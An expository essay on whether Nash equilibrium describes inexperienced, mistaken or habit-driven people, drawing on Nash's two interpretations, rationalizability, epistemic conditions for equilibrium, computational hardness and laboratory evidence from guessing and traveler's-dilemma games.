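# Does Nash equilibrium describe inexperienced or non-rational people in repeated social interactions?

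## What Nash equilibrium assumes about people

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best course of action depends on what other people do. Examples include two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge, firms setting prices in the same market, and colleagues deciding how hard to work on a shared project. The field's best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one per person, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own plan. The American mathematician John Nash developed it in his 1950 Princeton thesis, and economists and political scientists now apply it to subjects such as auctions, voting and arms control.

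Textbooks usually present Nash equilibrium with players who reason faultlessly and know the whole structure of their situation. Most people are not like that most of the time. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, asks whether game theorists mean to describe what people and institutions actually choose, and finds it remarkable that they have produced so much theory while largely ignoring this question. The question is hardest to answer for people who are new to a situation, make mistakes in it, or act out of habit. It also changes when the same people interact repeatedly.

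### The basic terms

In game theory, a game is a description of who acts, what each person can do, what each knows, and how each values every outcome. These values are numbers called payoffs. A solution concept is a rule that picks out certain outcomes of a game as its solutions, and Nash equilibrium is one of several such rules.

A strategy is a complete plan that covers every circumstance that could arise, including ones that never do. "Wait for him, but stop waiting once he has been late twice" is one example. The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed the idea of a strategy as a complete plan in 1921, and John von Neumann built a general theory on it in 1928 (Myerson 1999, *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*). Because a strategy already covers whatever the other players might do, a player can choose it before play begins. A theorist can therefore treat the players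 as choosing independently, even when they will spend years reacting to each other.

In Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competing firms, each firm takes its rival's output as given. Critics objected that a sensible manager would expect the rival to react. This objection loses its force if the rival's strategy includes its reactions, because the manager then takes the rival's plan as given, rather than its output.

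A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against given strategies of the others. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Write sᵢ for the strategy of player i, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's strategies, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

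Only one person's strategy changes in the comparison, so the inequality still holds if two people would gain by changing together but neither would gain by changing alone.

Some games have no equilibrium in which every player chooses a definite action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while a pursuer waits with a gun at one of them. If the fugitive has a good reason to choose a particular bridge, the pursuer can work it out and wait there. The equilibrium instead uses mixed strategies, in which a player gives each action a probability and leaves the choice to chance.

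Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose randomly among their actions. The proof starts with any set of strategies, one for each player, and shifts each player's probabilities towards the actions that would have given a higher payoff than the player's current strategy. Because the shift is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves some set of strategies unchanged, which can happen only if no player has a better action. The proof does not show that people adjust their strategies in this way or that they ever reach an equilibrium.

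### A team that depends on everyone

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only if they all keep to the hunt. *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath, 1998) applies this "stag hunt" to a team at work. Each worker chooses high or low effort, and high effort is a burden to the worker who makes it. The lowest effort in the team determines the output and so everyone's pay. Each worker's payoffs are as follows.

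| | All the others choose high | At least one other chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker chooses high** | 5 | 0 |
| **Worker chooses low** | 3 | 3 |

Everyone working hard is a Nash equilibrium, because a worker whose teammates all work hard gets 5 by working hard and 3 by slacking. Everyone slacking is also a Nash equilibrium, because a worker whose teammates all slack gets 0 by working hard and 3 by slacking. Every worker prefers the high-effort equilibrium, but no worker can move the team there alone.

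A worker who is unsure of the others can estimate the probability p that they all choose high effort. High effort then yields 5p on average, while low effort always yields 3, so high effort is the better choice when p is above 0.6. That threshold is hard to reach in a large team. With nine colleagues who decide independently, each must be about 94.5 per cent likely to choose high effort before the chance that all nine do so reaches 0.6. A worker who has no idea what the others will do, and so puts p at one half, should choose low effort, because high effort yields only 2.5 on average. In the two-person version, game theorists call the low-effort equilibrium risk dominant, meaning that it is the safer choice when one is unsure what the other will do.

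The difficulty is what Nash equilibrium assumes about people's beliefs, not selfishness. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, so neither needs to predict the other's choice, though both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the stag hunt, the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do, as Brian Skyrms points out in *The Stag Hunt* (2003).

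### Maximization and consistency

Mailath identifies two assumptions in Nash equilibrium and calls both heroic. The first, maximization, is that each person understands the situation and does what is best given their expectations. The second, consistency, is that those expectations are correct.

In the stag hunt, people can all act rationally and still not play an equilibrium. Suppose Bruce chooses high effort because he believes everyone else will, while Sheila, on the same team, chooses low effort because she believes everyone else will. Both are maximizing given their beliefs. But if they are the only two workers, Bruce gets 0 and Sheila gets 3, and each would wish to have done the opposite after seeing the other's choice, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. An observer who watched only Bruce could not have discovered this, because everyone choosing high effort is one equilibrium and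 everyone choosing low effort is the other, so any single worker's choice fits an equilibrium. Mailath concludes that we should predict the behaviour of the group.

With these payoffs and a small team, Bruce and Sheila could probably settle on high effort by talking beforehand. But suppose that a worker who slacks while all the others work hard gets 4 instead of 3. Everyone working hard is still an equilibrium, since 5 beats 4. However, Bruce now gains from his colleagues' hard work even if he plans to slack, so he has a reason to promise high effort in either case, and Sheila learns nothing from his promise. Mailath takes this point from the game theorist Robert Aumann. It suggests that we can't assume a sensible group will automatically have correct expectations about what its members will do.

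To maximize, people must also understand which actions are available and what they lead to, and they can fail to do so even when the rules are clear. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1912 that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw, but no player can compute which is true. Mailath thinks the larger obstacle is that in most situations people do not know they are playing a game. They have a rough idea of who else is involved and what might follow, and they fall back on rules of thumb from past experience, only some of which suit the situation.

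### Dealing with the same people again

The team in the stag hunt presumably works together for more than one week. Game theorists call a single round the stage game and the whole series the repeated game. In the repeated game, a strategy can depend on what happened in earlier rounds ("work hard until somebody slacks, then slack for a month"). Game theorists compare payoffs across time using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. It can be interpreted as the weight of the next round relative to this one, or as the chance that there is a next round. A payoff of 5 every week forever is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, which equals 5/(1 − δ).

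Suppose Sheila slacks this week and from then on copies whatever Bruce did the week before. Bruce can slack too and get 3 every week, or he can work hard from now on and get 0 this week and 5 every week after. Working hard is worth more if 5δ is greater than 3, which is the same condition as in the single round, with Bruce's patience, δ, in place of his confidence, p. But the calculation now depends on Bruce being right about how Sheila would respond to something she may never have seen him do.

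Responses of this sort involve threats, which expose a weakness of Nash equilibrium that does not depend on repetition. An example is a small bargaining game that Weibull (2000) uses in *Testing game theory* to discuss what experiments can test. One person proposes how to split a sum of money, either evenly or 90 to 10 in the proposer's own favour. The responder can refuse the uneven split, in which case neither gets anything. If we assume for now that both care only about their own money, it is a Nash equilibrium for the responder to plan to refuse the uneven split and for the proposer to split evenly. The even split is the proposer's best response to that plan, and the responder loses nothing by planning a refusal that never has to be carried out. Yet a responder who faced the uneven split would take the 10 per cent. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter concept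 that excludes such cases. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose plans remain best responses after every possible history, so that the players would carry out their threats. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the bargaining game, the proposer offers the uneven split and the responder accepts it.

In laboratory versions of this bargain, many proposers offer a sizeable share and many responders turn small shares down. Experimenters at first took this as evidence against subgame perfection. Weibull answers that they had assumed what the players' payoffs were. If a responder would rather have nothing than accept 10 per cent from someone who could have offered half, then the responder is not bluffing, and a proposer who expects the refusal splits evenly in the subgame perfect equilibrium. Payoffs stand for whatever people care about, so the concept does not assume greed,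 and any experiment on equilibrium tests assumptions about preferences, rationality and knowledge together. That seems right, but a theorist who may choose the payoffs after seeing the behaviour can fit almost anything, which is why Weibull wants experimenters to find out what their subjects prefer.

### Newcomers, people who err, and people of habit

Talk of "non-rational" players runs together people who depart from the two assumptions in quite different ways.

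Some people lack experience. A worker in the first week of a job may understand the pay scheme perfectly, want the best result and calculate without error, yet have no idea what the rest of the team does. Such a person can fully satisfy the maximization assumption but has no basis for correct expectations, which leads to outcomes like Bruce and Sheila's.

Other people understand the game but make mistakes. They misread a number, misjudge a close call, or do something they didn't intend. Their expectations may still be quite accurate, but small errors can matter a great deal to the people around them. If everyone in a team of ten intends to work hard but each fails 5 per cent of the time, there is a 63 per cent chance that a given worker's nine colleagues all work hard, and that worker is still better off working hard too. If each fails 6 per cent of the time, the chance drops to 57 per cent,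 and a worker who knows this is better off slacking.

Nash equilibrium can also describe people who follow habit and do not optimize at all, such as someone who works hard only because they always have. The definition requires that no one could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy, however they came to choose it. Ten habitual hard workers on one team are in a Nash equilibrium even if none of them has ever considered slacking. It is less clear whether they would stay in equilibrium if the payoffs changed, and whether anything other than luck put them there.

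One person can of course be all of these at once, a newcomer who errs and leans on habits from the last job.

### Nash's two readings

Nash saw that the mathematics of equilibrium did not settle what kind of people it described. The last pages of his 1950 thesis offer two interpretations. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held in the week of Nash's Nobel award, quotes both and notes that they appear in none of his other publications. This may help explain why generations of students learned only one of them.

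The reading of Nash equilibrium that became standard is about ideal reasoners who play a game once and know its full structure. Nash argued that a "rational" prediction of their behaviour should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce and use it, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to act differently. Such a prediction has to be a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise some player who believed it would depart from it. Nash called this reading "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". Even for ideal reasoners, the argument does not always yield a unique prediction. The stag hunt has two equilibria, so two such players could fail to coordinate, just as Bruce and Sheila did. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, later worked out what players would have to know and believe about each other for equilibrium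 to follow.

Nash's other interpretation, which he called "mass action", assumes much less about people. Each role in the game, such as buyer or seller, has a large population, and one person is repeatedly drawn at random from each population to play. These people need not know the structure of the game or be able to reason through it. They only "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of the actions open to them. Nash also assumed that the share of each population taking each action is stable. If people learn the average payoff of each action, they will use only the actions with the highest average payoff, and these shares then form an equilibrium.

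On this reading, a mixed strategy doesn't require anybody to choose at random. Mailath's 1997 working paper of the same title describes a market in which traders meet in pairs to divide gains of 4. Two cautious traders take 2 each, a bold trader gets 3 from a cautious one and leaves 1, and two bold traders reach no deal. If half the traders are bold, a bold trader earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a cautious trader earns 2 half the time and 1 otherwise. Both average 1.5, so nobody can gain by switching. Each trader can be always bold or always cautious, and the population is still in the equilibrium that a textbook would describe as each person mixing half and half. Biologists later arrived independently at a similar picture that needs no learning. In their models, animals inherit their strategies, and natural selection takes the place of experience in Nash's account.

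Mass action is the more promising interpretation for ordinary people, but it covers less than it may seem to. Nash assumed that the shares were stable but did not show that learning would make them so. He also assumed that people already have experience, which excludes newcomers. They use only the best actions once they know them, which excludes error and allows for habit only if experience can weaken it. Because partners are drawn at random, each is in effect a stranger, and nobody has a reason to teach, punish or reward them. The interpretation therefore doesn't cover Bruce, who works hard this week to change what Sheila does next week. Mailath has a similar reservation about models in evolutionary game theory, which assume that people ignore their own influence on others. He considers this believable in a large population but much less so in a small one.

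One question about each kind of player is whether either of Nash's readings, or a repaired version of one, applies to them. Since the assumptions of both readings are known to be strong idealizations, Weibull sensibly asks whether the predictions are roughly true when the assumptions are roughly true.

What Nash equilibrium must assume about people also depends on how it is used. A manager who forecasts that a new team will settle on high effort needs the members' expectations to match soon. A worker who takes "high effort" as advice needs to know that these particular colleagues will work hard, because working hard has a payoff of 0 if they don't. An analyst may only want to check an argument, such as a proposal that relies on everyone working hard under a bonus scheme in which each would gain by slacking. The analyst can then deliberately assume faultless players, as Myerson recommends,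 to distinguish the flaws of an institution from the flaws of the people in it.

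## Can people reason their way to equilibrium?

One defence of Nash equilibrium is that rational people who understand a game will work out an equilibrium and play it without any experience. First-time players have no record of each other's behaviour, but on this view it is enough that they know the payoffs and can assume the other player is sensible. In 1985 Robert Aumann called Nash equilibrium "the embodiment of the idea that economic agents are rational". Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen quote this phrase in *Philosophy of Game Theory* and then ask what could justify it.

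### What rationality rules out

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which actions such reasoning allows. An action is justifiable if it is a best response to some belief about how likely the other player is to take each of his possible actions. A rational player chooses only justifiable actions. If she thinks the other player is rational too, she should expect him to choose only justifiable actions. He must in turn be able to justify those actions by beliefs that give weight only to her justifiable actions, and so on without end. An action that can be justified at every level of this reasoning is called rationalizable.

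In a two-player game with finitely many actions, we can find the rationalizable actions by deleting every action that is not a best response to any belief, then repeating this on the smaller game that remains until there is nothing left to delete. This procedure assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know this, both know that they both know it, and so on. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* credits Tan and Werlang, and Bernheim, with formal proofs that rationalizability is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality.

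In the stag hunt, high and low effort both survive deletion. But that game has two equilibria, so a defender of the claim could reply that the only trouble rational people have is choosing between them. Bernheim's example is harder to dismiss because it has only one equilibrium. Bruce chooses a row, Sheila chooses a column, and each cell lists his payoff first, then hers.

| | Sheila: w | Sheila: x | Sheila: y | Sheila: z |
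|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bruce: a** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bruce: b** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Bruce: c** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| **Bruce: d** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

Sheila never has a reason to choose z. If she tossed a coin between w and y, she would average 3.5, 2, 3.5 or 0 against Bruce's four actions, while z gives her 1, 1, 1 or −1. Once Bruce sees this, he can rule out d, which is worth choosing only if she chooses z. The deletion stops there, with three actions left for each player.

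The only equilibrium is b and x, which gives each player 3. But Bruce can also justify choosing a if he expects Sheila to choose y. He can expect y because he thinks she expects him to choose c. He can think she expects c because she believes he expects w, and that she believes this because she thinks he expects her to expect a. This reasoning has returned to a and can repeat forever without either player being irrational. The same loop justifies c, w and y. So Bruce may choose a, expecting y, while Sheila chooses w, expecting a. He then gets 0 and she gets 7, although neither has reasoned incorrectly.

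Bernheim notes that two people who kept to the four corners of this game, and were equally good at outguessing each other, would average 3.5 each, which is more than they get in equilibrium. This comparison makes guessing look slightly better than it is. If Bruce thinks Sheila will choose either w or y, he should choose a only when he thinks the chance of y is above five in seven, because b gives him 5 against both. The players who miss this equilibrium are therefore rational, but also fairly confident about what the other will do.

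In some games, deletion leaves only the equilibrium. This takes one step in the prisoner's dilemma and many in Cournot's model of competing firms. Suppose two firms each choose an output, and every unit earns 12 minus their total output. A firm alone in the market would produce 6, and no belief about a rival justifies producing more. If the rival produces at most 6, the firm should produce at least 3. If the rival produces at least 3, the firm should produce at most 4.5, and if the rival produces at most 4.5, the firm should produce at least 3.75. Repeating these steps narrows the range toward 4, the equilibrium output. Bernheim proved that this happens in every two-player game in which a change in one player's choice always changes the other's best response by a smaller amount. In this example, the best response changes by half as much.

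The argument fails with three identical firms. Each firm will still produce at most 6, but a firm that expects its two rivals to produce 6 each has nothing to earn, so it can justify producing nothing. Other expectations can justify any amount up to 6. The only equilibrium has each firm producing 3, and the firms cannot reach it just by reasoning about each other's rationality. Even with two firms, the argument relies on several layers of "she knows that I know", and Bernheim thinks people are unlikely to check enough of them.

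### Which premise supplies correct beliefs

Bruce and Sheila can each be certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of this, and so on, and still fail to reach the equilibrium, because Bruce does not know what Sheila expects him to do. If he knew that she expected him to choose a, he would know that she would choose w, and he would switch to c.

Aumann and Brandenburger worked out how much knowledge of this kind is enough for equilibrium. In their usage, a player knows something if the player gives it probability 1. A player's conjecture is the probability that player gives to each combination of actions the others might take. Something is mutual knowledge if every player knows it, and common knowledge if, in addition, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger give three sets of conditions.

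| | Choices in equilibrium | Conjectures in equilibrium, two players | Conjectures in equilibrium, three or more players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs** | Each player knows their own | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge |
| **Rationality** | The players are in fact rational | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge |
| **What others do or think** | Mutual knowledge of the choices | Mutual knowledge of the conjectures | Common knowledge of the conjectures |
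| **Common prior** | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The first column follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium, since a rational player who knows what the others have chosen will choose a best response to it. In the second, Sheila knows Bruce's payoffs, what he expects of her, and that he is rational, so any action she thinks he might take must be a best response to his conjecture. The same holds for any action he thinks she might take. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, and together they form an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. This equilibrium is in the players' expectations, so the pursuer and the fugitive at the three bridges can have equilibrium conjectures and still end up at the same bridge, where the fugitive would wish to have chosen another.

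With three or more players, two of them may disagree about what a third will do. The common prior addresses this by requiring that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. The players then have the same conjecture about each person, and these conjectures form an equilibrium.

Aumann and Brandenburger show with an example why they need this assumption. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if the coins match, and Colin wins if they differ. Matt, who cannot affect them, either takes a sure 2 or bets, in which case he gets 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the sure 2. But suppose Matt sees a link between the coins that the other two do not. He still thinks each shows heads half the time, but he thinks they will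 match three times in four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. Everyone is rational and agrees about how often each person makes each choice, and all of this can be common knowledge along with their full conjectures, yet the result is not an equilibrium.

Aumann has argued that two rational people could not knowingly keep disagreeing like this, because each would treat the other's different opinion as evidence and adjust their own. Hargreaves Heap (2017), in *Game Theory*, answers that scientists with much the same evidence hold different theories without either side being irrational. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen accept Aumann's argument as a claim about where differences in belief ultimately come from. But they call the common prior "clearly false" as an assumption about a particular group of people, since in most real situations there was never an earlier stage at which the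 players knew each other's beliefs. That seems right for strangers, who come to a game with different histories and can't inspect each other's.

Mailath's objection is more basic and also applies to two-player games. The theorems assume that players know each other's conjectures, which he does not think is a significant improvement on assuming Nash behaviour from the start. The aim was to explain how people come to have correct expectations, but the explanation starts with people who already know what the others expect. Aumann and Brandenburger had partly anticipated this objection. They imagine a woman buying a car who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they say they don't want to make too much of the example. The example also relies on the salesman's long experience with other customers.

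According to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023), Barelli, Hellman, and Bach and Tsakas obtained Aumann and Brandenburger's results from somewhat weaker assumptions about common knowledge. In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) do not assume that players know anything about each other's rationality. They assume instead that each player has a set of plausible actions in every game and in every smaller game made by removing actions from it. A single belief must justify all of a player's plausible actions, and these actions must stay plausible after implausible ones are removed.

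These two conditions exclude the loop in Bernheim's game. No single belief justifies both a and c, because any belief that makes them equally good makes b better than either. Bruce's plausible set cannot consist of a alone either, since Sheila would then choose w and he would prefer c. Only b and x remain. Brandl and Brandt prove that in almost all two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, their conditions identify exactly the actions that players use in equilibrium, though not how often they use them. In a coordination game with two ways to succeed, the conditions permit either one or a mixture, and Brandl and Brandt say that the choice is a matter of convention. Their result is an advance on the older theorems, but it still assumes that the players share a judgement of what is plausible, which newcomers may not do.

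There is another reason to be wary of justifying equilibrium by assuming that people have so much insight into each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) points out that people who are transparent enough to know each other's plans could often reveal commitments too, and so could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Talk, theory, salience and uniqueness

Outside the theorems, the simplest way people might come to share expectations is to talk first. If a group reaches an agreement and everyone believes it will be kept, it must be an equilibrium, because otherwise someone would break it. Mailath accepts this for cases like a small team in the stag hunt, but often the parties want different agreements. For example, an employer and a job candidate may each have to name a high or a low wage, with no hire unless they name the same one. Both would rather agree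 than not, but the candidate wants the high wage and the employer wants the low one. Their conversation is then itself a bargaining game, so we still have to ask what people do in a game they haven't played before.

People may also keep agreements that are not equilibria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells an example from the philosopher Mathias Risse in which two people can each insist or yield. If both yield, they get 3 each. If one insists while the other yields, the first gets 4 and the second 2. If both insist, they get nothing. Suppose they agree to yield. Each could gain by insisting instead, so the agreement is not an equilibrium. Risse concludes that it may hold anyway, because each can see that the other faces the same temptation, that they will get nothing if both give in to it, and that yielding guarantees at least 2. However, anyone more than two-thirds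 sure that the other will yield does better on average by insisting, so the agreement is safe only if neither person is that confident in the other.

A second route to equilibrium is through theory. Nash argued that if ideal reasoners all knew a prediction of their play, it would have to be an equilibrium. Mailath replies that this presupposes a theory with a unique prediction, which is what is in dispute. Pearce describes a more everyday version, in which a player works out what the other will do by imagining himself in the other's place. The economist Hans Jørgen Jacobsen showed in 1996 that if a player imagines both roles, reasons well in both and assumes the other is like himself, his plan and his expectation of the other's play will form an equilibrium. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this equilibrium is in one player's head. If the game has several equilibria, the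 other player may have a different one in mind. The philosopher Isaac Levi also questioned whether someone who is still deciding what to do can predict it at the same time, as a player must when he imagines how the other sees him.

Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people often coordinate on a focal point, an outcome that stands out to all of them. Bernheim uses Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York but have not arranged where. Two natives will both go to Grand Central Station and two tourists will both go to the Empire State Building, so each pair meets. But when a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, no place stands out. Bernheim argues that coordination depends on whether both people recognise the same outcome as the obvious one, which he calls a question of psychology, not rationality. The payoffs do not show which outcome people will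 find obvious, so Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen think theorists will find it hard to build focal points into the mathematics.

Payoffs can themselves make an outcome stand out, but they may do so for two different outcomes. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argued that players should have no trouble settling on an equilibrium that all of them prefer. In the stag hunt, that equilibrium is high effort, but low effort also stands out because it is safe. For newcomers with a common background, a focal point is probably the most realistic of these routes to equilibrium, although they bring the shared expectation with them rather than deducing it from the game.

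The problem can remain even when a game has only one equilibrium, as Bernheim's game showed. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, asks more generally how players could obtain correct beliefs in a game they play only once, even if its equilibrium is unique. Mailath also mentions that the unique equilibrium may be needlessly risky. The following small game is an example.

| | Sheila: left | Sheila: right |
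|---|---|---|
| **Bruce: up** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bruce: down** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose evenly at random and average 3. But if Bruce chooses evenly and Sheila always chooses right, he averages only 2. If he instead chooses up three times in four, he averages 3 whatever she does. This cautious plan gives him the same average as equilibrium without requiring any belief about Sheila. Her cautious plan is to choose left one time in four. If both follow their cautious plans, they are not in equilibrium, because Bruce could do better by always choosing up.

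### When finding the equilibrium is itself too hard

Even people with perfectly shared expectations would still have to find the equilibrium. Nash proved that one exists, but his proof doesn't give a quick way to find it. Computer scientists have since proved that finding one is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a family of problems that always have a solution, but one that can be hard to find. We can picture such a problem as a huge set of points joined by one-way links, with at most one link into each point and at most one out. We are given a point that has a link out but none in, and the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. There must be one, because the path from the first point cannot go on forever through finitely many points. But that path may run through more points than any computer could visit, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. "Complete" means that finding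 an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the family, so a fast method for all games would solve every other PPAD problem quickly. The result holds even for games with two players.

If a powerful computer cannot find the equilibrium of a large game, we should not expect people to deduce it. But this result concerns the hardest cases as games grow. People can solve a game with two or three actions per player on paper, and computers have fast methods for games of any size in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In small games, players still face the difficulty of forming correct beliefs about what others will do.

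The effort of calculating an equilibrium can keep people from playing it, even when the calculation is possible. Halpern describes a game with a single player, who sees a long number and may guess whether it is prime. A right answer earns $10, a wrong one loses $10, and declining to guess earns $1. The only Nash equilibrium is to give the right answer. Computers can test for primes fairly quickly, but most people would sensibly take the dollar. The equilibrium depends only on the payoffs of each action, not on the effort of working out which action is best.

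Many patterns of behaviour can be equilibria when people interact indefinitely, but this does not make an equilibrium easier to find if there are three or more players. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that finding an equilibrium of such an infinitely repeated game is as hard as finding one in a single-round game with one fewer player. Three people who will deal with each other forever therefore face a problem as hard as two people who meet once, even if they will settle for an approximate equilibrium and every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

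The usual reply is that people can reach equilibrium without anyone computing it. Buyers and sellers can arrive at a market price that none of them could have calculated, and a population may reach equilibrium in a similar way, as in Nash's mass action interpretation. Mailath takes this view, and describes equilibrium as the resting point of a community whose members are "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior". This answers the claim that equilibrium requires brilliant individuals, but it doesn't show that populations reach equilibrium quickly. We could simulate such a population on a computer, and if it quickly reached equilibrium in every game, the simulation would be a fast method of finding equilibria. Nobody has such a method, so we should expect populations to reach equilibrium quickly only in some games. Borgs and colleagues add that in games with three or more players, no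 computationally efficient learning rule can be one that everybody always has reason to follow, because when the others follow it, a player can in general do better with something else.

In Bernheim's game, players who respond to each other's last choice may never reach the equilibrium, b and x. Suppose Bruce and Sheila start at a and w, and each then chooses the best response to what the other did last time. They move to c and w, then to c and y, then to a and y, and then back to a and w. They repeat this cycle for as long as they play, averaging 3.5 each.

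A population that reaches equilibrium by trial and error over many rounds is no longer inexperienced. Newcomers who will meet again still face the difficulty of reasoning their way to equilibrium. Bernheim points out that people who know they are in a repeated game choose strategies for the whole game, and the first time they must choose without knowing the other's strategy, just as they would in a single round.

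Unless the game can be solved by deletion, anyone who predicts that newcomers will play an equilibrium should therefore be able to explain where the newcomers' shared expectation comes from. Newcomers may still play an equilibrium without one, since Aumann and Brandenburger stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that people can blunder into an equilibrium. Nor does a failure to play equilibrium show that anyone was irrational. If Bruce chooses a on his first attempt, we learn something about what he expected of Sheila but nothing about how well he reasons. If he chooses d, he must doubt that she is rational. We could conclude that a player with these payoffs had failed to maximize only if Sheila chose z.

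## How people play a game for the first time

Initial play is what people do the first time they play a game, before they have seen any results. Experimenters study it by paying volunteers to play a game once, or to play many different games without learning the results. The volunteers sometimes play an equilibrium and sometimes play far from it.

### The guessing game

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to each write down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13), and people who tied split the prize. In other sessions, the target was half or four-thirds of the average.

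Suppose the fraction is two-thirds. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7. A guess above 66.7 never does better than a guess of 66.7 and sometimes does worse. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't be above 44.4, and if nobody guesses above 44.4, it can't be above 29.6. Repeating the argument leaves only 0, the game's one Nash equilibrium. If everyone guesses 0, they all share the prize, and anyone who guessed higher would lose their share.

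Players can therefore reason their way to equilibrium in this game, unlike in Bernheim's. But they need twelve steps to get below 1, and each step relies on everyone else having taken the one before.

In the first round, none of the 115 people asked to guess half or two-thirds of the average guess chose 0, the equilibrium, and only 6 per cent guessed below 10. The average guess was 27 when the fraction was a half and 37 when it was two-thirds. Anyone who guessed 0 would have lost, since the best guess was much higher (about 25 when the fraction was two-thirds, for example).

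Each group played four rounds, and Nagel wrote all the guesses on the blackboard after each one. In the two-thirds sessions, the median guess started between 28 and 35, depending on the group, and ended between 3 and 10. In the sessions with a fraction of a half, it started between 14 and 30 and ended at 2 or less, though only three of the 48 people guessed exactly 0 in the last round. In every round, the most common guess was about two steps below a starting point, which was 50 in the first round and the previous round's average after that. Guesses fell mainly because this starting point fell, and Nagel found no sign that most people were reasoning more deeply by the end.

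Choices also vary widely in much larger samples. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses data from 78,657 people who played eight classic games, including a version of this one, on a platform for economics classes. Some chose the equilibrium action, but many did not.

### Changing the payoffs but not the equilibrium

The guessing game takes many steps to solve, so people might miss the equilibrium only because the game is hard. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) presented ten simpler games. People played close to a Nash equilibrium in each one, but not after Goeree and Holt changed its payoffs.

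One pair of games uses the traveler's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised. Two travelers, Sheila and Bruce, have lost identical items, and each separately claims between 180 and 300 cents. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, then takes an amount R from whoever claimed more and gives it to whoever claimed less. If Sheila claims 300, Bruce does best to claim 299, which gets him 299 plus R. Sheila would then want to claim 298, and so on down to 180. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether R is 5 or 180 cents.

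When R was 180, close to 80 per cent of people made the lowest claim, and the average was 201. When R was 5, about as many made the highest claim, and the average was 280.

The size of R doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it changes how much a traveller loses by being wrong about the other. If Bruce claims 300, hoping Sheila will too, and she claims 180, he gets 175 when R is 5, only 5 cents less than if he had matched her. When R is 180, he gets nothing.

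Another set of games uses matching pennies, the game that Rowena and Colin played with their coins. Payoffs are in cents, with Bruce's first.

| | Sheila: left | Sheila: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Bruce: top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bruce: bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, both again choose evenly at random. Goeree and Holt then changed only Bruce's payoff for top and left, raising it to 320 in one version and lowering it to 44 in another. Bruce's equilibrium probabilities must leave Sheila indifferent between left and right, and her payoffs haven't changed, so he should still choose top half the time. Only Sheila's probabilities should change.

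| Bruce's payoff for top and left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| **320** | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| **44** | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Nearly everyone in Bruce's position chose top when it could pay 320 cents, and nearly everyone avoided it when it could pay 44, although the equilibrium prediction for them was the same in both versions. Most of them chose the action with the higher average payoff, given what people in Sheila's position actually did. Top averaged about 85 cents against 74 for bottom in the first version, and 43 against 48 in the second.

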